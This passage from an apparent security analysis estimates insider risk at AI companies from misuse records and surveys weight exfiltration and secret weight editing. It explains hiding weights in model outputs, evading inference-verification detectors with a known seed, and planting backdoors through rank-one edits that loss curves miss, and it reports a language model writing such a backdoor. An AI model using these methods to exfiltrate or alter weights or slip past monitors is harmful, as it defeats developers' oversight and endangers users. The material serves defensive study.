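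| Institution | Count | Person-years with access | Rate per 10,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS | 462 proven violations, 2012–2021 | about 863,000 | 5.4 |
| Facebook | 52 dismissals, January 2014 to August 2015 | about 27,000 | 20 |
| Google | 80 dismissals for all security reasons, 2018–2020 | about 300,000 | 2.7 |
| Denver police | 25 officers punished in ten years | about 14,000 | 18 |
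| NSA | 12 proven violations, 2003–2013 | unknown | unknown |
| Police, national tally | more than 325 firings, suspensions or resignations, 2013–2015 | unknown | unknown |

Facebook's rate is almost four times the IRS's, and Facebook staff at the time had little to stop them. Facebook's rate may be somewhat off, because the company reported fewer than 13,000 employees at the end of 2015, so the 16,000 people with access presumably included contractors. The Denver figure combines the Associated Press's count with a force of roughly 1,400 officers. The Google workforce of 100,000 is an estimate from CPO Magazine's *Leaked Documents Indicate Google Fired Dozens for Data Misuse* and covers everyone at the company, whether or not they had access to sensitive data. The NSA's rate would equal the IRS's only if about 2,100 people had been able to query its collection systems, but the real number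 was almost certainly much larger.

Among institutions that published enough data to calculate a rate, the rates range from about 3 to 20 per 10,000. The IRS's rate of 5.4 is the best documented, and the IRS has logged and investigated lookups for a long time.

To apply a rate to an AI company, let N be the number of people with access, r the rate per person-year and T the number of years. The expected number of violations is NrT. If violations happen independently of one another, the chance of none at all is exp(−NrT), and the chance of at least one is

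P = 1 − exp(−NrT).

At the IRS's rate, 500 people over three years (1,500 person-years) would commit an expected 0.80 violations, with a 55 per cent chance of at least one. The rate for access violations that also involved disclosure is 27/462 as high, about 0.31 per 10,000 person-years, which gives about a 5 per cent chance of at least one.

| Kind of violation, over three years | 500 people | 50 people |
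|---|---|---|
| Any misuse, at the recorded rate | 55% | 8% |
| Misuse with disclosure, at the recorded rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Any misuse, if the true rate is five times higher | 98% | 33% |
| Misuse with disclosure, if the true rate is five times higher | 21% | 2% |

The factor of five is an assumption, chosen to show how much an undercount matters. It isn't unreasonably high. If Stamos was right about "hundreds" at Facebook, and that meant about 200 on top of the 52 recorded, then the recorded number was about a fifth of the true one.

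Cutting the number of people from 500 to 50 lowers the expected number of violations tenfold in every row. The probability of at least one violation falls by a smaller factor in the rows where it was close to 100%. With a fivefold undercount, the expected number of violations over three years is four for 500 people and 0.4 for 50.

The formula also treats everybody as equally likely to offend. If misuse clusters, for example because some teams tolerate snooping and others do not, more companies will have no violations and a few will have several. For the same average rate of misuse, the chance that a company has at least one violation would then be lower than the table gives.

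### Browsing and theft

Most of the people in these counts looked up a girlfriend, a neighbour or a basketball star out of curiosity, and took nothing away. Chatbot conversations invite the same kind of curiosity, perhaps more, since people tell chatbots things they would not write on a tax return. The IRS and Facebook rates seem a fair first guess for staff who can open users' conversations. At a company with 500 such staff and no better controls than the IRS had, at least one improper reading within three years is more likely than not. At Facebook's rate, the probability would be about 95 per cent.

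People have no reason to open a weights file out of curiosity, because it contains billions of numbers, so the 55 per cent is very weak evidence about theft. The disclosure cases are closer, because the employee passed protected information to someone who had no right to it. But the 27 in which the IRS also substantiated improper access are a poor match for a researcher whose job is to work with weights. That researcher is allowed to open them and breaks the rules only by taking them out. The better comparison may be all 49 proven disclosures, including the other 22, in which the IRS did not substantiate improper access. Using all 49 raises the three-year probability for 500 people from 5 to 8 per cent.

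Google's record points to a much higher number. If its dismissals in 2020 had the same mix as the allegations, about 31 of the 36 people had mishandled confidential information. That is roughly 3 per 10,000 person-years, ten times the IRS's rate for access with disclosure. At that rate, a group of 500 people would have a 37 per cent chance of at least one case over three years. Staff of a technology company have former colleagues at competitors, friends in the press and job offers to consider, which most tax clerks don't. Frontier laboratories have these cases too. OpenAI parted ways with three researchers in autumn 2026, saying they had violated its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

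But forwarding a memo is very different from copying several terabytes of weights. Some of the people Google dismissed may have thought they were only discussing work. The 37 per cent figure is plausible for some confidential material leaving a company of that kind, but far too high for the theft of a model if theft requires a willingness to commit an obvious crime. We can't tell from the dismissals how much lower the figure for theft should be.

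### Offences nobody sees

The rates in the table include only people who were caught. Using them in the formula gives the chance that a company will catch someone, assuming it detects abuse as well as the IRS or Facebook did. The chance that someone abuses their access is higher, and how much higher depends on the quality of the logs and whether anyone reads them.

Technology companies' logs may not always be reliable. In a lawsuit reported by CyberScoop, a former head of security at WhatsApp, which Meta owns, alleges that about 1,500 engineers could move or steal user data "without detection or audit trail". The company disputes his account, and no court has ruled on it. If he is right, a count of violations at WhatsApp during that time would have been close to zero regardless of how many occurred.

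Poor detection also weakens deterrence, which widens the gap between the recorded rate of abuse and the true rate. IRS employees know that the agency logs their lookups and that colleagues have lost jobs over improper ones, which presumably deters some of them. At a company where staff know that nobody checks, more people would abuse their access and fewer would appear in the records, so a fivefold correction, taken from Facebook's case, could be too small.

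Undercounting may be less severe for theft of weights, because copying is much more conspicuous than reading. But Linwei Ding's uploads went unnoticed in Google's logs for nineteen months, so even a theft that leaves a record may not be counted in time.

### Recruited insiders

The records of tax and police departments mostly measure abuse that staff commit on their own initiative, such as looking up what a neighbour earns, rather than on behalf of a foreign intelligence service. Private investigators and suspects occasionally bribe them. *AI Security Priorities* describes states as actively recruiting insiders to obtain American AI technology, and puts the possible commercial value of a model's weights in the billions of dollars. An insider who is offered a large sum, or whose relative is threatened, is more likely to abuse their access.

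Recruitment also changes the arithmetic. Ordinary misuse grows with the number of people who have access, because each of them brings their own temptations. A recruiter needs only one person. So it makes sense to give recruitment its own rate, λ successful recruitments per company per year, which does not depend directly on N:

P = 1 − exp(−NrT − λT).

Nobody has measured λ. As an illustration, if it were 0.05, or one successful recruitment per company every twenty years, the chance of a disclosure over three years would rise from 5 to 18 per cent with 500 authorised people, and from 0.5 to 14 per cent with 50. Cutting the list from 500 people to 50 would therefore remove nine-tenths of the ordinary risk but barely reduce the risk from recruiters.

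That conclusion is probably too pessimistic, because λ will probably fall when the list shrinks. A company can vet and monitor 50 people more closely than 500, and a recruiter with fewer targets is less likely to find one who is in debt or has a grievance. But there is no reason to expect λ to fall tenfold when N does, because a foreign intelligence service that knows which 50 people matter can concentrate on them.

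AI researchers also differ from tax clerks in ways that favour the company. They are very well paid, many hold shares that a theft would devalue, and their careers depend on their reputation in a small field. This should make them less likely to steal for ordinary sums of money, but it would probably do little to deter someone acting from conviction or under threat.

### One leak outweighs the rest

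The 462 violations do not include the largest known leak of American tax records, because the man responsible, Charles Littlejohn, was a contractor. He applied in 2017 to work as a consultant to the IRS, intending to obtain and disclose Donald Trump's tax returns, according to a letter from the House Judiciary Committee (2025). He gave Trump's returns to the New York Times in 2019. In 2020 he took the returns of thousands of the country's wealthiest people and gave them to ProPublica. He evaded the agency's checks on large transfers and worded his searches broadly to hide what he was after, according to the Justice Department's *Former IRS Contractor Sentenced for Disclosing Tax Return Information to News Organizations*. He later pleaded guilty and went to prison.

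Estimates of the damage grew after his sentencing in January 2024, when officials spoke of thousands of returns. By May the IRS had sent notices to more than 70,000 people, and by February 2025 it had notified 405,427 taxpayers, 89 per cent of them businesses.

Ordinary violations affected far fewer people. In fiscal year 2021 the IRS notified 51 taxpayers as a result of 11 violations, or between four and five per violation. If that year was typical, all 462 violations affected about 2,100 taxpayers, and Littlejohn alone affected about 190 times as many. The employee count would have given a good estimate of how often misuse occurred but missed nearly all of the harm. The NSA's list has the same gap. It omits Edward Snowden, the contractor who had taken a huge collection of the agency's secret files a few months before the inspector general wrote, because the senator had asked only about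 misuse of interception powers.

Littlejohn's leak supports only a very rough estimate of the rate of catastrophic leaks, because it is a single event. Counting employees and the 5,066 contractors who had access in 2023, there were about 914,000 person-years of access in a decade and one such leak. At that rate, the chance of a catastrophic leak among 500 people over three years would be about 0.16 per cent.

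This estimate should not reassure an AI company. Most people with access to tax systems handle one return at a time and could not have taken 400,000 without months of conspicuous work. Very few had access as broad as Littlejohn's. If 1,000 people did, the one leak happened in 10,000 person-years of dangerous access, and the same 500 people would have a 14 per cent chance of a catastrophe over three years. Anyone who can copy a model's weights has dangerous access in this sense, because the weights are useful only as a complete set and are taken as one. The figure of 1,000 is a guess, but using it instead of 91,000 raises the estimated risk almost ninetyfold, and a company can find out how many of its own people have that kind of access.

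Littlejohn also took the job in order to leak. Few people take tax-processing jobs for that reason, so the rate of abuse among ordinary employees reflects few such cases. A famous AI model could attract more people who take a job in order to leak.

### What no known thefts can tell us

As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The Llama and Mistral leaks are consistent with this if they are regarded as leaks by people who had legitimately received the weights, rather than as thefts. How strongly the lack of confirmed thefts suggests that employees rarely steal models depends on how many chances there have been.

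Let E be the total person-years during which someone was able to take weights. If thefts occur at rate r per person-year, the chance of seeing none is exp(−rE). A rate that puts this chance below 5 per cent is hard to reconcile with a record with no thefts. The chance is 5 per cent when rE is about 3.0, so with 95 per cent confidence the true rate is no higher than 3/E. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

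Nobody outside the companies knows E, the number of person-years of access. Suppose that five companies each gave 200 people such access for three years. Then E is 3,000, and the upper limit is 3/3,000, or 10 thefts per 10,000 person-years. That is nearly twice the IRS's rate for misuse of every kind. At that limit, a company with 500 people would have a 78 per cent chance of a theft within three years. Having no publicly known thefts is compatible with that rate, but also with one near zero. If AI staff stole weights as rarely as IRS employees combined unauthorised access with disclosure, we would expect 0.09 thefts in those 3,000 person-years and a 91 per cent chance of seeing none. Ruling out a high rate would take far more person-years without a theft.

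The limit also assumes that the public would have heard about every theft. In the earlier example, half of thefts are detected and a fifth of those are disclosed, so the public hears about only one in ten. The 3,000 person-years then count as 300, which raises the limit to 100 thefts per 10,000 person-years. At that rate, a company with 500 people would expect five thefts a year. That is implausibly many, so the limit is too high to be useful.

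A larger E would lower the upper limit. With 50,000 person-years and full disclosure, the limit would be 0.6 per 10,000, and the three-year probability for 500 people would be at most 9 per cent. The industry may reach 50,000 person-years before long if companies keep giving more staff access to weights, but wider access would also create more opportunities for misuse.

### Expert judgements

Published expert opinion on insider attacks mostly expresses likelihood in words rather than numbers. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as "moderately likely" to attack a model's integrity by secretly altering it, and consider states the most likely attackers. They give neither a probability nor a period. They acknowledge that the two categories overlap, because intelligence services recruit company staff. In the terms used above, they think that λ matters more than Nr. This is a judgement about motives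 and resources, and disciplinary records could not confirm or refute it.

The AI 2027 project's detailed scenario of AI development, published in 2025, went further and had China steal a leading American company's weights early in 2027. The project's *Security Forecast* drew in part on anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops on AI security, and its writers stress that many of the predictions are highly uncertain. The scenario describes one course of events that its writers find plausible, so it does not give a value of P. The polls are some evidence, since respondents may know of incidents they can't discuss, but people who attend such workshops are also likely to be those who worry most about AI security.

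Fourteen forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* (2026) gave a 7 per cent chance that the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face would be confirmed to have involved the theft of any OpenAI weights. The question covers only that incident and does not mention an insider. A theft that nobody confirmed by the end of 2026 would count as a no.

These expert judgements tend to be higher than the 5 per cent that the IRS's disclosure cases imply for 500 people over three years, and they seem more accurate. The 5 per cent leaves out recruiters, people who take a job in order to steal, and thefts that nobody notices. High pay and the size of the files make theft less likely, but probably not by enough to offset those omissions. For a company where hundreds of people can copy the weights, 5 per cent looks low as a central estimate. Estimates above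 about 20 per cent depend on an opinion about foreign intelligence services or on counting ordinary corporate leaks as model thefts.

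## Taking the weights

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without access to its weights by sending it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, requires only customer accounts. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and said they had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

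Weights are worth stealing only if they offer more than distillation does. The White House science office wrote in April that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Defense One (2026) reported. Stolen weights perform as well as the developer's copy because they are the same numbers. The thief can run them unmonitored, and the developer has no account to close. Delaney and colleagues add that a thief could train away the model's safety measures and use the model to automate their own AI research.

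A thief who has only the weights still needs software that can run a model of that design and enough fast memory to hold it. Kimi K3, for example, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K3*. The chip maker AMD puts the checkpoint at about 1.56 terabytes and ran it on eight data-centre chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64, which the cloud company Northflank interprets as advice for running a busy service rather than the minimum needed to run the model. A company or a state could get eight such chips, but most individuals could not.

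The thief would still lack the knowledge needed to build the next model. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) distinguish weights, which give immediate use of one model, from the techniques used to build it, which can improve every later model. The weights reveal some of those techniques, but not the training data or the failed experiments. A stolen model therefore loses value as the developer releases better ones.

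### How long two terabytes takes

A model with P weights, each stored in b bits, takes up Pb/8 bytes, so a trillion weights at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes. If the company lets at most 20 gigabytes a day leave the machines that hold the weights, moving the whole file takes 100 days. Compressing the weights to one bit each shrinks the file to 125 gigabytes, which takes about six days to move.

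Anthropic introduced limits of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as one of more than 100 security controls. It called them preliminary and did not publish the rates, so the 20 gigabytes here is only an illustration. The company expects the limits to eventually be low enough that even a thief who had compromised much of its systems would struggle to finish copying the weights before being noticed.

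An upload limit has to leave room for the text that customers receive. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A limit of 20 gigabytes a day would therefore serve about 670,000 users. A service with 100 million daily users would send out 3 terabytes of text a day, which is more than the entire 2-terabyte model. A strict limit is feasible for a research cluster that serves no customers, but a popular service needs a separate limit for each group of machines. Someone also has to monitor the total, because fifty sites with a daily limit of 20 gigabytes each could together release the whole model in two days.

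The sixteenfold figure also holds only if the company stores its weights at 16 bits. Kimi K3 already uses about four and a half bits per weight. Its checkpoint would take 78 days to copy out at 20 gigabytes a day, and compressing it to one bit per weight would cut that to about 18 days, a four- to fivefold reduction.

### How far a model can shrink

Brown and colleagues study an attacker who has broken into a server and reached unencrypted weights, and still has to get them out over the network. The defender inspects outgoing traffic, so the attacker hides the weights inside the model's ordinary answers and collects them through fake customer accounts. The paper does not cover how the attacker got in.

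Developers normally compress a model to run it cheaply, so it has to work straight after compression. A thief can accept a copy that barely works and repair it later with further training. The researchers tested this on two small open models, using MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score after repair |
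|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 16 (original) | none | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| 7 billion weights | 16 (original) | none | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The paper's headline figure of sixteenfold compression is for the 1.15-bit version of the smaller model, but the actual compression is closer to fourteenfold. The repair used a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the original training data. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same repair, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file. But MMLU scores understate the damage. On ordinary web text, the repaired model gave the correct next token about a third less probability, on average, than the original did.

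The larger model lost far more, but the researchers used only a twentieth as much text to repair it, so the two results are hard to compare. They suspect that bigger models compress better, because a 70-billion-weight model kept a low reconstruction error at 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction. They did not test whether the compressed model could still do anything useful. It seems reasonable to fear that a frontier model could be compressed tenfold or somewhat more, but the paper's upper figure of a hundredfold is an extrapolation.

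To turn size into time, Brown and colleagues use

T = Mc / (ENs),

where T is the number of days, M the model's size in bits and c the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N the number of accounts the attacker controls and s the share of the output that can carry hidden data. They apply it to a model of 1.8 trillion weights. With their highest values for N and s, a text-only service would leak the whole model in 6,000 days, or in 188 days after 32-fold compression. If each account also received one image a day, the times would be 118 days and under four.

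The chance of finishing undetected is (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the chance of detection on any one day and T is the number of days. The paper sets p at 0.1 per cent, which gives the attacker a 0.2 per cent chance over 6,000 days and an 83 per cent chance over 188. These results depend heavily on p. If p were 1 per cent, the chance over 188 days would fall to 15 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that they hold p fixed even though a busier attacker would be easier to notice. They also assume more compression than either small model withstood without a clear loss.

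The researchers tried three defences. The first, training a model so that its weights were harder to compress, raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10 per cent. The second regularly rearranges the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces taken at different times don't fit together, but the researchers found that an attacker could largely undo this. The third and most promising was a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and it remained fully readable after a short period of further training. The researchers did not test deliberate attempts to remove it, and heavy compression might also damage it.

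### When the thief works in the building

Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude a physical insider, who could copy the weights onto a USB drive. Such an insider also starts with access that an outsider gains only after a difficult break-in, since a researcher authorised to work with the weights has access to them as part of their normal work.

Two terabytes fit on a portable drive. An insider who can connect one to the right machine can ignore a network limit and gains little from compression. The insider also risks detection only once, while making the copy, rather than every day like an attacker who needs 188 days. Stopping or detecting the theft then depends on whether some control blocks or reports the copying itself.

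The finding about compression still matters for insiders who can move data only over the network, such as remote staff. An employee who needs 100 days to take the weights has to stay employed and keep up the deception for more than three months, but one who needs six days could do it within a notice period.

Making weights harder to compress does little to stop someone who carries them out on a drive, and rearranging them does nothing to stop someone who takes a complete copy at once. Watermarks are more useful against insiders, because the company knows whom it gave access to. If it marked each copy differently, a leaked copy could narrow the suspects to a few people. But the company would need to obtain the stolen weights to read the mark, and it couldn't do that if a buyer kept them private.

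In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) also treat insiders as a separate problem from the attack they aim to stop. Their system checks a model's answers for hidden data. A model picks each word partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A trusted second machine with the same prompt and seed should pick the same words, apart from occasional differences due to rounding, so a server that hides data in its choice of words produces too many mismatches. The researchers estimate that checking would lengthen the theft of a 1-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200 days on a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day.

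A delay of 200 days is useful because the stolen model would lose much of its value in that time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a rival starting from scratch 200 days later would need over 40 per cent less computing power to reach the same performance. But the check covers only the model's answers. Rinberg and colleagues list developers with valid credentials as a different route to the weights, which needs its own access controls.

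Inside knowledge can make leaks of model weights harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, built a detector that adds up weak evidence over many answers, and tested it on four open models. When the simulated attacker did not know the seed, the detector typically raised the alarm within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could alter only words that had been almost tied with another choice, where honest machines also disagree. On two of the models, the detector then missed nearly every leak across 250 answers. An engineer who runs the servers is more likely than an outsider to have the seed.

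The detector missed a leak of about 0.03 bits per token. A leak that slow is a poor way to steal a model, because 2 terabytes of weights would take more than 500 trillion tokens, or 33 trillion after sixteenfold compression. But a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that checking can slow the theft of weights but cannot stop small secrets from leaking. A company that encrypts its backups therefore has to guard the keys as closely as the weights.

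### Ideas that fit in a conversation

Some of a developer's most valuable secrets are small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a better way to train a model or prepare its data. They write that an outsider can learn some of these insights from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, though others need thousands of lines of code. A page of text is more than 600 million times smaller than a 2-terabyte model, so no limit on data transfers would stop it.

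The report lists 44 ways to obtain insights without authorisation, in nine categories that range from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. Most come from RAND's earlier work on weights. Six are new:

- risks from former employees
- elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone in conversation
- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside them
- reading over someone's shoulder
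- planting training data so that a model later gives insights away

Five of the six involve what people remember, say or let others see. An insider who understands a technique doesn't have to copy any files, so there may be no transfer to detect. According to the report, former employees are a feasible route even for an amateur with a budget of $1,000. A company's own coding assistant may also show employees work they aren't meant to see if it can read the whole codebase.

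These judgements came from 20 experts whom RAND consulted around a workshop in May 2025, and the 44 entries are possibilities, not recorded incidents. The experts ranked human intelligence, meaning the use of people to obtain secrets, as the greatest concern. Much of that concern was about employees who accidentally say too much at a conference or a party, which is not misuse as defined here.

The report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. At its second-highest level of protection, no single insider should be able to reach all the secrets, which would also limit what a planted employee could learn. At the highest level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff may have to live on site. These rules hinder research because many advances come from combining ideas. The experts largely agreed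 about the need for protection and the harm to research, but not about whether the protection justified the harm.

Meetings are a weak point for compartmentalisation because people from different teams explain their work to one another. The recorder found in OpenAI's conference room could have captured such explanations. Researchers said the case showed why AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*).

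Whether insights or weights are more valuable depends on the buyer. An insight is of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A criminal group would probably prefer finished weights, while a well-funded competitor may gain more from a training method, which it can also get by hiring someone who knows it.

### Models used only inside the company

Developers often use their best models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before its launch, and Anthropic used Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Delaney and colleagues argue that stealing an unreleased model is "likely no easier (and possibly harder)" than stealing a public one.

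The argument concerns outsiders, and it is plausible in their case. A popular model runs on many machines, often in other companies' data centres, all of which have to send data to people outside the company. An internal model can run in fewer places, and little of its output needs to leave the company, so the transfer limit can be far lower.

The risk of theft by employees, by contrast, is probably greater while a model is still in development. More researchers have reason to handle its weights then, and more checkpoints exist, some without safety filters. The reward for stealing it is also greater. Delaney and colleagues expect internal models to become more attractive targets if companies withhold those that speed up AI research. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, so a rival who wants its abilities has more reason to recruit an insider.

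The theft of an unreleased model might also be harder to discover afterwards. Hobbyists identified Mistral's leaked model by its answers, but few people outside the developer would recognize an unreleased model's answers, so a buyer could pass the model off as their own.

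## Changing the weights in secret

An insider who can overwrite a model's weights can change the model that everyone else goes on using, whereas copying the weights leaves the original unchanged. Limits on outgoing data would not prevent overwriting, because nothing has to leave the company.

Banerjee and Aarne divide such attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. An attacker could sabotage a coding model by causing it to make more mistakes for everybody, or subvert it by causing mistakes only in one government's software, so that the attacker can break in later. Subversion includes backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present) and secret loyalties (a trained, undisclosed tendency to advance somebody's interests).

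Sabotage is usually easier to notice, because developers constantly measure their models' abilities. But Banerjee notes in a separate post that an attack can worsen a model's real-world performance without lowering its benchmark scores, and that even a visible drop can be hard to trace to its cause. Bugs that only slow down development fall outside the two categories, so the interference ByteDance alleged against its intern probably does too.

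### Four routes to an altered model

The most direct way to change the weights is to open the saved file and edit some of the numbers. An insider can also replace the file with a model trained elsewhere, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap. Both methods require write access to the storage or the servers, which infrastructure engineers often have.

The remaining methods tamper with training. An insider can add poisoned examples to the training data or alter the training code, for instance so that some examples count for more than they should. Many researchers work on data and code all day, so this access looks ordinary.

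Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned data the main danger. They worry most about insiders in the later stages of training, where the data is mostly private and, they suspect, less carefully vetted. They rank direct changes to the weights lower because they think such changes are easy to detect. But their examples are crude, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise. An insider who knows the research on model editing could make much more precise changes.

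### The arithmetic of a small edit

Researchers developed weight editing for an innocent purpose, to correct facts in a model without retraining it. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published ROME, which changes one fact at a time, and in 2023 MEMIT, which can change thousands at once. A ROME edit has the form

W' = W + uvᵀ,

where W is one of the model's weight matrices and u and v are lists of numbers. The term uvᵀ is the table that results from multiplying every number in u by every number in v, so the weight in row i and column j changes by uᵢvⱼ. Mathematicians call such a table a rank-one matrix. In a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, the edit touches all 67 million entries, but 16,384 numbers are enough to specify it. At 16 bits each they take up 33 kilobytes.

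When an input x reaches the edited matrix, the output is

W'x = Wx + u(v·x).

The product v·x is large if x resembles v and close to zero if they are unrelated. The edit therefore adds a multiple of u to the output when x resembles v and changes little else. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of updating a model to name Friedrich Merz instead of Olaf Scholz as German chancellor. Here v would match the model's internal representation of the chancellorship, and u would push the answer towards Merz.

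The same arithmetic can make a model assert a falsehood. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Mithril Security edited an open model to do this in 2023 and uploaded it to Hugging Face, and how the model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. Edits can also outlast later training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that backdoors researchers planted with an editing method called BadEdit survived fine-tuning, which easily overwrites simpler backdoors planted through poisoned data.

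Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft changed more than the facts a model states. They altered seven neurons (single units within a layer) in a model with 8 billion weights, which made it issue a command of their choosing in at least 98.8 per cent of test cases that contained a trigger and in none that did not. The attack was less reliable on a larger model, working in at most 84 per cent of cases in the comparable test. The researchers explicitly name insiders with write access as a threat to companies that build their own models.

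Editing weights also takes less skill than it used to. On 2 November 2026, researchers at MIT introduced the term "weight-space programming" for using a general-purpose language model to rewrite another network's weights from a written instruction, according to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026). *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes one of their demonstrations, in which changing 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

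Later that month, *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) tested whether five language models could plant hidden behaviour in the same way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in a small news classifier by changing 119,300 of its 494 million weights, without running the classifier. The classifier then labelled every test article containing the trigger word as sports news. Its accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.79 to 94.50 per cent, or 22 more mistakes in 7,600 articles. None of the other four models succeeded on all three networks tested, and the networks were tiny by frontier standards. Still, an insider with write access may soon need little expertise to plant hidden behaviour.

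### Looking for an edit in the loss curve

During training, developers track the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Developers usually record the loss for every saved checkpoint, and Banerjee and Aarne argue that tampering shows up against this record. This seems right for crude sabotage, since random noise in the weights makes the loss jump and zeroed weights are visible in the file.

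A targeted edit, by contrast, can be hard to see in the loss because the loss is an average over tokens. If an edit changes the loss by Δ on a fraction f of tokens, the average changes by fΔ. An enormous change of 10 on one token in a million shifts the average by 0.00001, which nobody would notice on a chart.

Edits also have side effects on unrelated text. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) measured these on Wikipedia passages and reported them as perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the rise in loss is the natural logarithm of the ratio of perplexity after the edit to perplexity before it.

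| Edit | Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, one fact | GPT-2 XL | 17.80 | 44.51 | 0.92 |
| | LLaMA-3.2 | 9.46 | 9.59 | 0.01 |
| | Qwen-2.5 | 7.43 | 8.07 | 0.08 |
| MEMIT, 1,000 facts | GPT-2 XL | 17.80 | 17.90 | 0.006 |
| | LLaMA-3.2 | 9.46 | 10.78 | 0.13 |
| | Qwen-2.5 | 7.43 | 7.66 | 0.03 |

The damage from an edit varies widely. A single ROME edit made GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, obviously worse, whereas a thousand MEMIT edits to the same model had little noticeable effect. Zeng and colleagues' edits did even less damage. In their main tests, the average gap between the original and edited models' predictions on inputs without the trigger was at most 0.003. This gap equals the expected rise in loss on text that the original model would write. A rougher version of their edit produced gaps as high as 6.9, so a careless attacker's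 edit can show up in the loss curve.

The smallest detectable rise in loss depends on the comparison. If the company reruns the same test on the same checkpoint, the two results should agree almost exactly, and a rise of even 0.003 would be suspicious. But a company that still has a trusted copy of that checkpoint can compare the files instead. The loss curve is most needed when training has continued since the last save, but that training also changes the loss. Banerjee also doubts that developers in a hurry check the loss.

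Benchmarks are no more sensitive. One of the edited models completed 37 of 88 computer tasks, compared with 41 for the original, a difference that could easily be chance. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) likewise reports largely unchanged scores on four benchmarks after five consecutive malicious edits. Routine measurements therefore reveal crude tampering but not careful edits.

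### Looking for an edit in the weights

Anyone who has the original weights can subtract them from the suspect file. If nobody was supposed to change the model, any difference proves there is a problem. An edit is harder to detect when it arrives with a legitimate update, because ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly all the weights. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier without tampering, more than 99.99 per cent of its weights changed.

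A rank-one edit might still stand out, because it changes every row of the matrix along the same direction. If honest training changed every entry of an n by n matrix independently and at random, the edit would become conspicuous once its typical entry exceeded about 2/√n of the typical honest change, which is about 2 per cent for n = 8,192. The singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by strength, could then find it. *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes monitoring fine-tuned models through the strongest pieces of the difference from the base model. But real fine-tuning isn't random. It also pushes the weights hard in a few directions, and an edit can hide among them.

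Tests for backdoors in model updates catch some kinds and miss others. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, summarized the difference between a small base model and each update in one page and had a language model read it. The language model flagged 40 of 47 updates in which training on poisoned examples had planted a redirected web address, and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged none of 12 updates that altered a single character of the address, and none of 48 backdoored adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Running each updated model on six sample tasks and comparing its predictions with the base model's worked at least as well, catching 46 of the 47 updates and 41 of the 48 adapters.

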